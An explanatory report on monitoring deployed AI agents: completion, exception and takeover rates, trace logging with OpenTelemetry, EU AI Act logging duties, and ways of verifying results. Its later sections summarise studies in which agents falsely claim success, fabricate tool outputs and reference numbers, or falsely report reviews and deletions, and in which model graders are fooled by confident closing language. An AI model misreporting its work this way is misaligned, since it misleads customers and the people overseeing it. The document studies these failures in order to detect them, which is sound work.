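# Operational telemetry for AI agents: task completion, exceptions and human takeover

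## What is measured when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act over several steps towards a goal. For example, an agent handling a customer's complaint can look up the order, decide whether the refund policy covers it, refund the customer and write to them. Operational telemetry is the data an agent records while it does real work, and the counts and rates that people calculate from that data. Organisations can use it to track how often the agent completes its tasks correctly, runs into errors, and needs a person to step in.

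There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common features as some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. The agents it covers mostly use a language model to choose what to do next. Such systems increasingly change things as well as look things up. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, put the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

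### How an agent differs from a web service and a chatbot

Much monitoring practice comes from web services. A web service takes a request and returns a response with a status code, a number that signals success or failure. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says a dashboard should normally include some form of the four "golden signals", which are latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how close the system is to full). Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* counts three kinds of response as errors: a server failure (code 500), a response that breaks a commitment such as a one-second time limit, and a response that has the success code 200 but the wrong content. Wrong answers reported as successes are therefore an old problem, but they are harder to catch in an agent because of everything it does between the request and the final response.

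An AI agent chooses much of its path as it goes, unlike a conventional service, which follows a path its programmers wrote. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a post on Salesforce's engineering site, Banerjee points out that two attempts with identical code and instructions can diverge. An agent might call the refund tool on one attempt, and on the other tell the customer "I have processed your refund" without calling it, leaving the invoice open. Monitoring shows no obvious errors in the second case because no operation failed.

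An agent's closing message describes work in another system, and the message alone doesn't show whether the work took place. A chatbot can also be wrong, but a person can judge its text before acting on it. Some of an agent's work is also hard to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. Early mistakes can also carry into later steps. If an agent invents an inventory figure, it may then order far too much or far too little stock.

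Monitoring an agent means checking its actions as well as its result, because an agent can reach the correct result and still do something wrong along the way. Banerjee describes an agent that refunds the right invoice but also alters another customer's record. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the record of its actions against them. On 424 records of simulated customer service in telecoms, retail and air travel, the tool found rule violations that scoring by outcome alone had missed. *AgentSpy* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that pass every test of the final result while also doing things unrelated to the task.

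The best documented live case is a small study, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which followed one personal-assistant system for eight weeks and described 22 incidents in which something failed while all automated indicators looked normal. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of its code), but people reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, after they had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one incident, a bug saved an error page where news signals should have been, and a language model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, which the user received as a routine digest. Wu selected incidents because they raised no alarm, so the study cannot show how common such failures are, and the people who ran the system also classified its failures. The study does show that a system can fail for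 weeks while its technical status looks healthy. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), concludes that detecting such failures requires reading the content, because the status codes look normal.

### Terms for what happens in a run

Suppliers and researchers use different names for the same things, so an organisation has to define its terms before it counts anything. The examples here come from an agent that books restaurant tables.

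| Term | Meaning | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to its end | A user asks for a table for four on Friday, and the agent works until it stops |
| Step | One decision or tool call within a run | The agent looks up which restaurants have a free table |
| Trace | The ordered, linked record of everything logged in a run | The searches, the replies and the booking call, in sequence |
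| Claimed completion | A run that the agent or its software marks as finished successfully | The agent reports that the table is booked |
| Verified completion | A run whose result a person or program has checked against the task and found correct | The restaurant's own list shows four people on Friday under the right name |
| Exception | A logged departure from normal execution, such as a failed tool call, timeout, repeated loop or blocked action | The booking site does not answer within 30 seconds |
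| Silent failure | A wrong result that raised no exception and no takeover | The agent books Saturday, and the party finds out at the door on Friday |
| Intervention | Any human input during a run that permits, corrects, redirects or stops it | The user approves a deposit |
| Takeover | An intervention in which a person assumes a decision or action the agent was meant to carry out | The user telephones the restaurant and books the table herself |

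The difference between claimed and verified completion matters most. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two by calling the full record of an attempt the "transcript" and the final state of the surrounding system the "outcome". A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

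Several of the terms overlap, which leads to double counting. A run can have an exception in its trace and still be a verified completion, for example when the booking site times out and the agent's second attempt works. Every takeover is an intervention, but an intervention such as approving a deposit is not a takeover, because the agent still makes the booking. IMDA describes both kinds of intervention, saying that a person working alongside an agent may take over its work or may pause it and ask for a change.

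If the booking site times out and recovers, and the agent then books the wrong day, the run has logged an exception, so the wrong booking does not count as a silent failure. A count of silent failures will therefore be lower than a count of all wrong completions. Wu uses the term differently, for any failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on, which includes failures where an alert arrived with no usable information. Counts made under the two definitions cannot be compared.

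### Testing before release and telemetry on live work

Before release, developers test an agent on tasks whose inputs and success criteria they have written. In an example from Anthropic, the agent handles a refund request, and an automatic check confirms that the ticket is marked as resolved and the refund as processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than $100 and that a confirmation was sent. Developers can run the test as often as they like, each time from a clean starting state, and no customer loses money if the agent makes a mistake.

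Live work differs from those tests in ways that limit what they can predict. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is at least partly in operation. It argues that controlled tests cannot account for the dynamics of real use, and that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. IMDA adds that some failures, especially among several agents working together, may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. Both publications call for monitoring in addition to testing.

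Telemetry does not include the correct outcomes needed to grade an agent's work. When a customer complains, for example, nobody has written down in advance how the complaint should be resolved. Anthropic credits production monitoring with providing "ground truth on how agents actually perform" and, in the same comparison, faults it for lacking ground truth for grading. The two statements are compatible because live data show what the agent did with real customers, but somebody still has to establish whether it should have done it.

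Rao and colleagues also separate two kinds of monitoring that are easy to confuse on a single dashboard. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up and responsive across its infrastructure, while functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. If an agent answers every request within seconds but pays the wrong people, only functionality monitoring would show the problem. In their workshops and literature review, they found no standard set of metrics for deployed AI systems, so two suppliers' "success rates" may measure quite different things.

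### An invented refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer's refund agent receives 10,000 requests a week and runs once for each. Each run takes about 30 steps, which makes about 300,000 steps a week. The agent reads the message, identifies the customer, finds the order, checks the policy, calls the payment tool, updates the record and replies, with many smaller look-ups in between. Every run ends in one of three ways.

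| How the run ends (invented figures) | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent marks it complete | 9,400 | 94% |
| The agent hands it to a person | 350 | 3.5% |
| The run stops on an error | 250 | 2.5% |

The 94% is a rate of claimed completion. It doesn't measure whether the right customer received the right amount, or whether the agent was correct when it refused a refund and closed the request. Published checks on other agents have found many claimed completions to be wrong. If one in twenty of this invented agent's claims were wrong, it would produce 470 bad results a week, nearly twice the number of runs that stop on an error, and its rate of correct completion would be 89.3%.

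The 3.5% figure does not distinguish between reasons for a handover. The agent may have passed on a large refund because the retailer told it to, or it may have been unable to work out what to do next. The figure also omits runs that the agent should have handed over but did not, and any of the 9,400 runs in which an employee approved a payment or corrected an address before the agent finished. It does not measure whether the employees who took over made the right decision.

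The 2.5% includes only runs that ended in an error. A run that hit a timeout at step 12 and recovered is among the 9,400, so the share of runs with at least one exception could be far higher. The figure also doesn't show what the agent had already done when it stopped. If it paid the customer at step 24 and failed at step 27, before updating the order, the record still shows a refund due, and a second attempt might then pay the customer twice.

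### Choosing what to divide by

A rate means little unless its denominator is stated. In the invented example, the 250 error stops can be correctly reported as one in 40 runs or one in 1,200 steps, a 30-fold difference. A manager who wants to know how many customers are affected needs the rate per run, while an engineer looking for an unreliable tool will learn more from the rate per step, or per call to that tool.

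Per-step success rates can make an agent look more reliable on long tasks than it is. If each of the 30 steps in a run is right 99% of the time, steps succeed or fail independently, and one wrong step spoils the run, only about 74% of runs (0.99^30) will be correct. Getting 94% of runs right would require getting about 99.8% of steps right. Real agents repair some of their mistakes and compound others, so this calculation is only a guide, but an agent that is 99% accurate per step can still be wrong for a quarter of customers. A per-step rate also changes with the length of runs. If an update cut the invented agent's runs from 30 steps to 20 and the number of error stops stayed at 250, the error rate per step would rise by half, although customers would notice no difference.

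A completion rate per run also needs a rule for counting retries. If the retailer's software reruns each of the 250 stopped requests and the agent marks 200 of them complete, claimed completions rise to 9,600. That is 96% of the 10,000 requests but 93.7% of the 10,250 runs. A customer who returns several times is less likely to succeed every time than on any single attempt. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

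Breaking failures down by time shows whether they cluster. If requests to the invented agent are spread evenly through the week, about 60 come in each hour. If 100 of the 250 error stops fell within one two-hour outage of the payment system, then roughly 84% of the runs in those two hours failed, against 1.5% in the rest of the week, a difference that can't be seen in the weekly rate of 2.5%.

Ranking the list by money instead of by number of runs can change its order completely. Suppose the 350 requests handed to people average $600 and all the others average $40. People then decide 3.5% of the runs but about 35% of the money requested. Counting runs also hides differences in what they cost, since an agent stuck in a loop, calling one tool again and again, still counts as one run. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026) recommends tracking an agent's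 cost both per session and over time, partly because such loops run up charges quickly.

### Why the three measures belong together

The three endings in the invented example add up to 10,000, so no share can fall without another rising. If the retailer instructs the agent to hand over less, handovers might drop from 350 to 100 the next week while claimed completions climb from 9,400 to 9,650. The agent may have handled the extra 250 requests well and saved staff some work, or it may have guessed and turned those handovers into silent failures. The raw rates would be the same in both cases, with 96.5% complete, 1% handed over and 2.5% stopped on an error.

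Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report raised two hazards that apply here. One is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people are under pressure to improve it. A team with a target for fewer handovers can meet it by making the agent less cautious. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Software can log claimed completions, handovers and error stops with almost no effort, but to verify a refund, staff must compare the request with the policy and the payment record, and they cannot do this for all 9,650 runs. They could do it for a sample of the requests that the agent would previously have handed over, and this would distinguish the good week from the bad one.

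## Recording what an agent did

To check even a sample of refunds, staff need a record of each run that shows what the customer asked for, what the agent did and who allowed it. The completion, exception and takeover rates are calculated from the same records, so they omit any event that wasn't logged.

### One refund from request to outcome

In the invented example, a customer asks for a $120 refund for a coffee machine that arrived broken. The retailer lets the agent refund up to $100 on its own, so an employee has to approve this request. The table shows the events a later reviewer of the run would need most.

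| Time (invented) | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:02:05 | Request | The customer's message, the order number and a new run identifier |
| 10:02:07 | Model call | The model's name and version, and its request to look up the order |
| 10:02:08 | Tool call | The name of the look-up tool and its argument, the order number |
| 10:02:09 | Tool result | One coffee machine, $120, delivered nine days earlier |
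| 10:02:15 | Permission check | The $100 limit, the $120 request and the result, "approval needed" |
| 10:11:40 | Human input | The employee's identity and her approval of $120 to the original card |
| 10:11:42 | Final action | The payment tool's arguments, the approval's identifier and the payment system's reference number |
| 19 days later | Later outcome | The customer's complaint that no money came, because the card account had closed |

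Everything logged on the Monday is true and shows no error, so the retailer counts this invented run among the week's 9,400 claimed completions. It learns only from the complaint that the customer did not get the money, and it can connect the complaint to the run only if it stored the order number or payment reference with the run identifier. The wait for approval was 9 minutes 25 seconds of the 9 minutes 37 seconds between request and payment, so for runs like this one a chart of the agent's speed would mostly measure how quickly employees answer.

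### The fields each event needs

Each event needs enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to work out later what happened and whether anyone can still undo it. The right-hand column below lists the matching names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common telemetry format so that tools from different suppliers can read the data. Most of the AI-specific names come from *Gen AI*, the project's list of fields for generative AI.

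| Field | What it helps to establish | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which events belong to the same run | `trace_id` |
| Event and parent identifiers | Which event started which | `span_id`, `parent_span_id` |
| Conversation identifier | Which runs belong to the same exchange | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Start and end time | The order and length of events | Part of every span |
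| Agent and model version | Whether results changed after an update | `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Tool, arguments and result | What the agent requested and what came back | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Error type | What kind of exception occurred | `error.type` |
| Authority used | Which account, rule or approval allowed the action | None on the AI list |
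| Human decision | Who approved, changed or stopped what | None on the AI list |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the action, and until when | None on the AI list |
| Business reference | Which payment, order or ticket the action changed | None on the AI list |

An agent's log needs separate fields for the model version requested and the version that responded, because the two may differ. In an example from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an application requests `gpt-4o` and gets a response from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. An organisation that logs only the requested name won't see when the provider updates the model, and may be unable to explain a resulting fall in its completion rate.

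The conventions lack names for fields that record permission. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company article, argues that the conventions serve developers looking for bugs and leave out what auditors need, such as who authorised the agent and whether its limits held. They also have no way to tie an approval to the specific action it allowed. An organisation can add its own fields for this. For the invented refund, these would record the agent's payment account, the $100 rule and the employee's approval, including the exact amount and card she approved.

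A yes-or-no field for reversibility can't record when an action stops being easy to reverse. The invented retailer might be able to cancel the $120 refund until the payment provider processes it that night. After that, it would have to ask the customer to send the money back. If the log includes the deadline, staff can see which mistakes to deal with first.

### How linked spans make a trace

A span is OpenTelemetry's record of one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Every span carries the identifier of its trace, an identifier of its own and, unless it is the first, the identifier of the parent span that started it. Monitoring software gathers the spans that share a trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them as a tree, even when they come from several computers and arrive out of order. Under the conventions for agents, part of the invented refund run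 looks like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├── chat                        (the model asks for the order)
├── execute_tool find_order
├── chat                        (the model proposes a $120 refund)
├── execute_tool issue_refund
└── chat                        (the model writes to the customer)
```

The `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run, and the spans inside it cover the model and tool calls. The permission check and the employee's approval do not appear because the conventions have no span for either. Unless the retailer adds its own spans, the nine-minute wait shows up as an unexplained gap before `issue_refund`.

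OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require only the names of the operation and the model provider on every `invoke_agent` span. Software adds the agent's version and the conversation identifier when they are available, and an error type when the operation ends in an error. It leaves out the messages to and from the model unless the organisation opts in. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a supplier's promise that its agent "supports OpenTelemetry" whether the log will show how much the agent paid, or to whom.

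### The conventions in late 2026

The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry formed a working group for them in April 2024, and Greptime describes changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how software records chat messages. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools.

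In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the new repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The old page now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, and the older list of fields marks every current name as moved. Wang explains that the project is still developing the fields, on their own schedule. An organisation that wants a field for approvals should check the new repository before creating its own.

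In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that when a library writes a field under one name and a dashboard queries another, the dashboard shows zero and no error, so the mismatch can go unnoticed. In May 2026 he compared libraries described as supporting the conventions and found many departures. One sent every number as text. Another attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own, so a count of steps based on tool spans would be too low. Even OpenTelemetry's own Python library wrote an older set of fields unless the user switched to the new one. The comparison is one engineer's judgement and the libraries may have changed since, but his advice to inspect the raw output takes little effort to follow. If an exception rate drops to zero on the day of a software update, the most likely cause is a renamed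 field.

### Where records break

One customer's problem can produce several requests, and software can treat them as one case only if they share an identifier. If a customer wrote to the invented refund agent three times about one order and the agent closed each request, a log without a shared identifier would show three claimed completions. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic could not reliably link requests to its API into sessions. The identifier also has to be where other software will look for it. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the website software Drupal, describes spans that carry the link in undocumented prefixes on tags. Every dashboard has to decode these prefixes separately, and one change introduced a prefix that no existing tool could read.

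The record is split further when agents pass work to other agents. The system in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) has five agents, each with its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Sending the trace identifier with each message between agents would link these logs directly. AWS's guidance *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* lists failure to do so among the common faults, because it leaves fragments that nobody can reassemble. Even with a log, finding the cause of a failure is hard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, on which the best of three initial methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

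The same break occurs between companies. If a payment company runs the tool that the invented refund agent calls, the retailer's trace contains the request and the reply, and the payment company's trace contains the steps in between. The MCP conventions allow the two traces to form one tree, but only if both companies pass on the trace identifier and the retailer can see the payment company's spans. Otherwise the retailer has to rely on a shared reference number and a contract requiring the payment company to look it up when something goes wrong.

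Some actions never pass through a logged tool. Wang notes that spans exist only where someone has set up the software to write them. An agent that can run code might send a payment from inside a script, and the trace would show only a single `execute_tool` span for the script, with no separate record of the payment. A retailer can look for such payments by listing every payment made from the agent's account and searching for the tool call that matches it. A payment without a matching call points to a gap in the logging or to misuse of the account.

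Some outcomes arrive late. The complaint in the invented coffee-machine example came 19 days after the run, and if the retailer deleted traces after two weeks, nobody could find out which card the agent had paid. The complaint also counts towards the week of the run, so the retailer has to revise that week's completion rate after publishing it. One way to record the change is to add an evaluation event to the log, such as OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which carries a score and a label such as "pass" or "fail".

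### The record of an action and the agent's account of it

A trace contains both records of tool calls and text written by the model, and the two look alike on a screen. When the software around the model runs a tool, it records the tool's name, arguments and result, regardless of what the model later claims. The closing message to the customer is only the model's own text. In Banerjee's example, the agent announced a refund but never made it, so the trace would contain the message but no payment span. The retailer can therefore search for runs in which the agent promised money but the trace shows no payment.

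A tool result is better evidence of a payment than the agent's message, but it may show only that the payment system accepted the request. The payment system's ledger is better still, because it shows whether the money left. An agent's explanation of why it acted is also generated text, so it can give an investigator a lead but does not establish the cause.

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, apply the same principle to agents that write software. They want the "harness", the software that surrounds the model and controls its tools, to tie completion to evidence such as tests instead of to the agent's assertion. They define eight kinds of evidence, including actions, verification, human interventions and outcomes. In a controlled trial on one task, the barest harness left only the finished code change, while the fullest also left a reproduction of the fault, a diagnosis and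 a check of each requirement. One task is enough to show that the harness's design determines what an auditor will find, but not that agents do better work with a fuller harness.

Records of human decisions need the same caution. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an officer who approves cancelling two operations. The agent cancels one, then asks for approval again while the other remains active. The log contains a genuine approval, even though only one of the approved cancellations took place. The study ran 3,300 approval episodes and compared each decision with the resulting state of the system, instead of asking a language model to judge. A retailer can do this on a small scale by comparing the amount an employee approved with the amount in the payment ledger.

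### Storage, privacy and protection from alteration

Full records of model calls grow quickly because each call usually resends the conversation so far. Suppose 15 of the 30 steps in a run of the invented agent are model calls, and each adds 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) to the conversation. Storing the full input every time takes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 15,000 = 120,000 tokens per run, eight times as much as storing each token once. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 runs a week produce about 4.8 gigabytes, or about 125 gigabytes in six months. That fits on a laptop, so the retailer has little reason to discard records to save disk space. But monitoring suppliers often charge by volume, and an agent that reads long documents or screenshots can produce far more data.

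Organisations often cut costs by keeping only a sample of traces. If they select the sample as each run starts, they can't pick out the runs that will go wrong. If the invented retailer kept a random tenth of its traces, nine out of ten later complaints would have no trace. It could instead keep the small fields (identifiers, amounts, approvals and errors) for every run, and the full text for a sample and for runs that ended badly.

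The text is also the most sensitive part of the record. A refund conversation can include names, addresses and card details, and tool arguments can repeat them. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave the text out by default. An organisation that chooses to record it can put it on the span, where anyone with access to traces can read it, or put it in separate storage and leave a reference on the span. Greptime reports that the conventions recommend separate storage for large or sensitive volumes. Separate storage also lets the organisation delete a customer's words on request and keep the record of the payment.

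Consent rules can bias the measures. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that always collects totals such as token counts and tool durations, but collects traces with prompts and arguments only from users who opt in. If the platform cannot read a user's setting, it assumes no consent. This protects users well, but checks of completed work that rely on those traces cover only users who opted in, and their tasks may differ from everyone else's.

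A log is weak evidence if the people or agents it describes can edit it, so the agent's account should have no permission to edit or delete the log. AWS warns against storing logs in an editable form without integrity controls. One common control is a hash chain, in which the software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry therefore changes every hash that follows. If the organisation regularly copies the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators cannot alter, an auditor can recompute the chain and detect the change. The chain does not show that an entry was true when written, or that the software logged every action.

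### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in certain regulated products and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. The invented refund agent probably would not count as high-risk, since Annex III does not list ordinary retail refunds. If the retailer used a similar agent to screen job applications, the logging duties would normally apply. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

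| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer | Design the system so that people can understand and monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
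| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |

Article 12 sets purposes for the log and mostly leaves the fields to the provider. The log must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and it must support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A recruitment agent's provider must therefore decide whether to log each approval. It has good reason to log them, because under Article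 14 the people in charge should be able to override the system, and without a record of their decisions it would be hard to show that they ever did. TinyFish points out that the OpenTelemetry conventions have no standard event for these decisions.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a system whose errors surface after a year may need a longer one. The minimum covers only logs that a company controls. A deployer that rents an agent may control few of its logs, and its contract has to specify how it will access the rest.

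None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

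## Measuring whether tasks were completed correctly

A log can meet every legal requirement and still not show whether a customer got the right result. An organisation can check this using the agent's own claim, the state of the systems the agent changed, the user's later behaviour, expert review or a model grader. The table shows what each method would cost and what it would miss for the hypothetical refund agent.

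| Source of truth | Cost | What it misses (invented refund agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | Almost nothing | Refunds that the agent announced but never made |
| System state | Engineering work at the start, then little per run | Refunds that reached the customer but broke the policy |
| User's later behaviour | Days or weeks of delay | Overpaid customers, who have no reason to complain |
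| Expert review | Several minutes of skilled time per run | Anything the log left out, and every run that nobody reviews |
| Model grader | One or more model calls per run | Wrong results that look convincing on paper |

### How often agents wrongly claim success

Several studies have compared agents' reports with independent evidence of what the agents had done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In τ²-bench, a program compares the final database with the correct one. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long cases they pursued on behalf of patients. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the tool calls to see which files each agent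 had opened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents.

| Study | False or misleading reports | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | 616 (36%) claimed success | 1,730 failed runs |
| *BABA-Bench* | 233 (32%) came from runs with required outcomes missing | 717 clear claims of completion |
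| Smyth and colleagues | 622 (80%) claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap | 774 runs that left at least one file unread |
| Yang and colleagues | 162 (37%) contained a false or unsupported claim | 435 work reports |

These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which agents are more honest. Advani's 36% is a share of failed runs, but an organisation with a live agent knows how many times the agent claimed success, not which runs failed. If all 8,146 successful runs in Advani's data ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false.

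Advani found that false claims made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. Because only one domain allowed such checking, Advani treats its effect as a hypothesis. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

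The 80% figure from the file reviews comes from only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues made hard because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their result does show that a false claim can hide missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Yang and colleagues' figure comes from real work, but an inaccurate sentence in a report does not mean that the task failed, because the code may work even if the agent misdescribed a test.

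False claims of completion often come from agents that stop early. In *BABA-Bench*, 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished before completing the required work, and 219 reached the action limit. An exception log would probably show the 219 and miss most of the 744. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that used up its query quota during a Gmail clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

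Agents can also complete a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in simulated physical spaces, and one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them. Some of the invented refund agent's 250 runs that stopped with an error may also have completed the task, because a run can crash after paying the customer correctly.

### Checking the state of the system

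A program can check each refund against the payment ledger. Once someone has written it and obtained permission to read the ledger, it can check every run at very little cost. It should take the payment reference from the payment tool's result, not the agent's message, because the agent may make one up. In another case from *AgentDecept*, an agent encountered login and system errors while returning an Amazon order, made up tool outputs and return numbers, and claimed success.

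The ledger can show that the invented retailer paid a customer $40, but not that the policy allowed it. It is even less useful when the agent refuses a refund, because no money moves and the ledger looks the same whether the refusal was right or wrong. A program can apply simple parts of the policy, such as a 30-day limit, but it can't easily determine whether a photograph shows damage from delivery or from use.

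Benchmarks avoid this problem by specifying the correct final state in advance, but the people who write the specifications make mistakes too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The models' accuracy was clearly higher on this corrected set. A retailer that writes its own checks should therefore have someone review a sample of the runs that fail, in case the checks are wrong.

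### Learning from what users do later

Users find failures that no automatic check covers. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent said it had fixed a database that was missing its tables. The developer restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its new routine threw away every instruction it was meant to run.

This kind of check shifts work to the user. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a disputed claim took 4.3 further messages from the user on average and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time users spent reading and replying. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of those messages, compared with 18% of messages in other sessions.

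Complaints are also a biased measure of correctness. If the hypothetical agent refunds $60 instead of $40, the customer probably won't complain, but a customer might complain when the agent correctly refuses a refund. The number of complaints could be higher or lower than the number of mistakes. Repeat contacts about the same order are a broader signal. The retailer can count them for a fixed period, such as 30 days, before finalizing each week's completion rate.

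Published evaluations rarely measure results over time. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers and found that 83% used technical measures such as task success, while 5% measured anything over time. These shares are rough, because the paper's separate figures for technical measures in academic and industry papers are both higher than the 83% it gives for all papers.

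### Expert review and how teams use it

An expert can read the request, policy, trace and ledger and decide whether a refusal was fair. At five minutes a run, reviewing 200 of the invented agent's runs would take about 17 hours. The expert still depends on what was logged. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that agents withdrew after users disputed them, and could not classify 56 because the logs did not show what state the work had been in.

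Most of what is known about how teams check the work of live agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 running pilots, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. They report that 74% of these systems rely mainly on human evaluation, with experts, operators or users checking the output.

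That figure comes from only 31 people. They could choose several methods, so it shows how many teams use human evaluation, not how many rely mainly on it. Among the same respondents, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules. Even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited through events and their own professional networks, some companies did not allow their teams to take part, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They collected the data between April and November 2025 and describe the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

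The interviews better explain why teams rely on people. A compiler and a set of tests can check a coding agent's work within minutes, but most of the other agents had no such check. Teams whose agents handled insurance learned about mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Every interviewed team that used a model grader also used human review. Some had the grader score its confidence in each response, sent low-scoring responses to experts, and had people check a random share of the high-scoring ones.

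### What a model grader can judge

A model grader uses the record of a finished run to classify it as a success or failure. It is cheap enough to run on all 9,400 completions claimed by the hypothetical agent and, unlike a ledger check, can be used where a policy needs interpretation. Its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong.

Advani tested five models as graders, each with five sets of instructions, on a mixture of real and false successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. The best combination scored 0.64, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The graders tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was done, and giving them the full task specification did not raise the best score.

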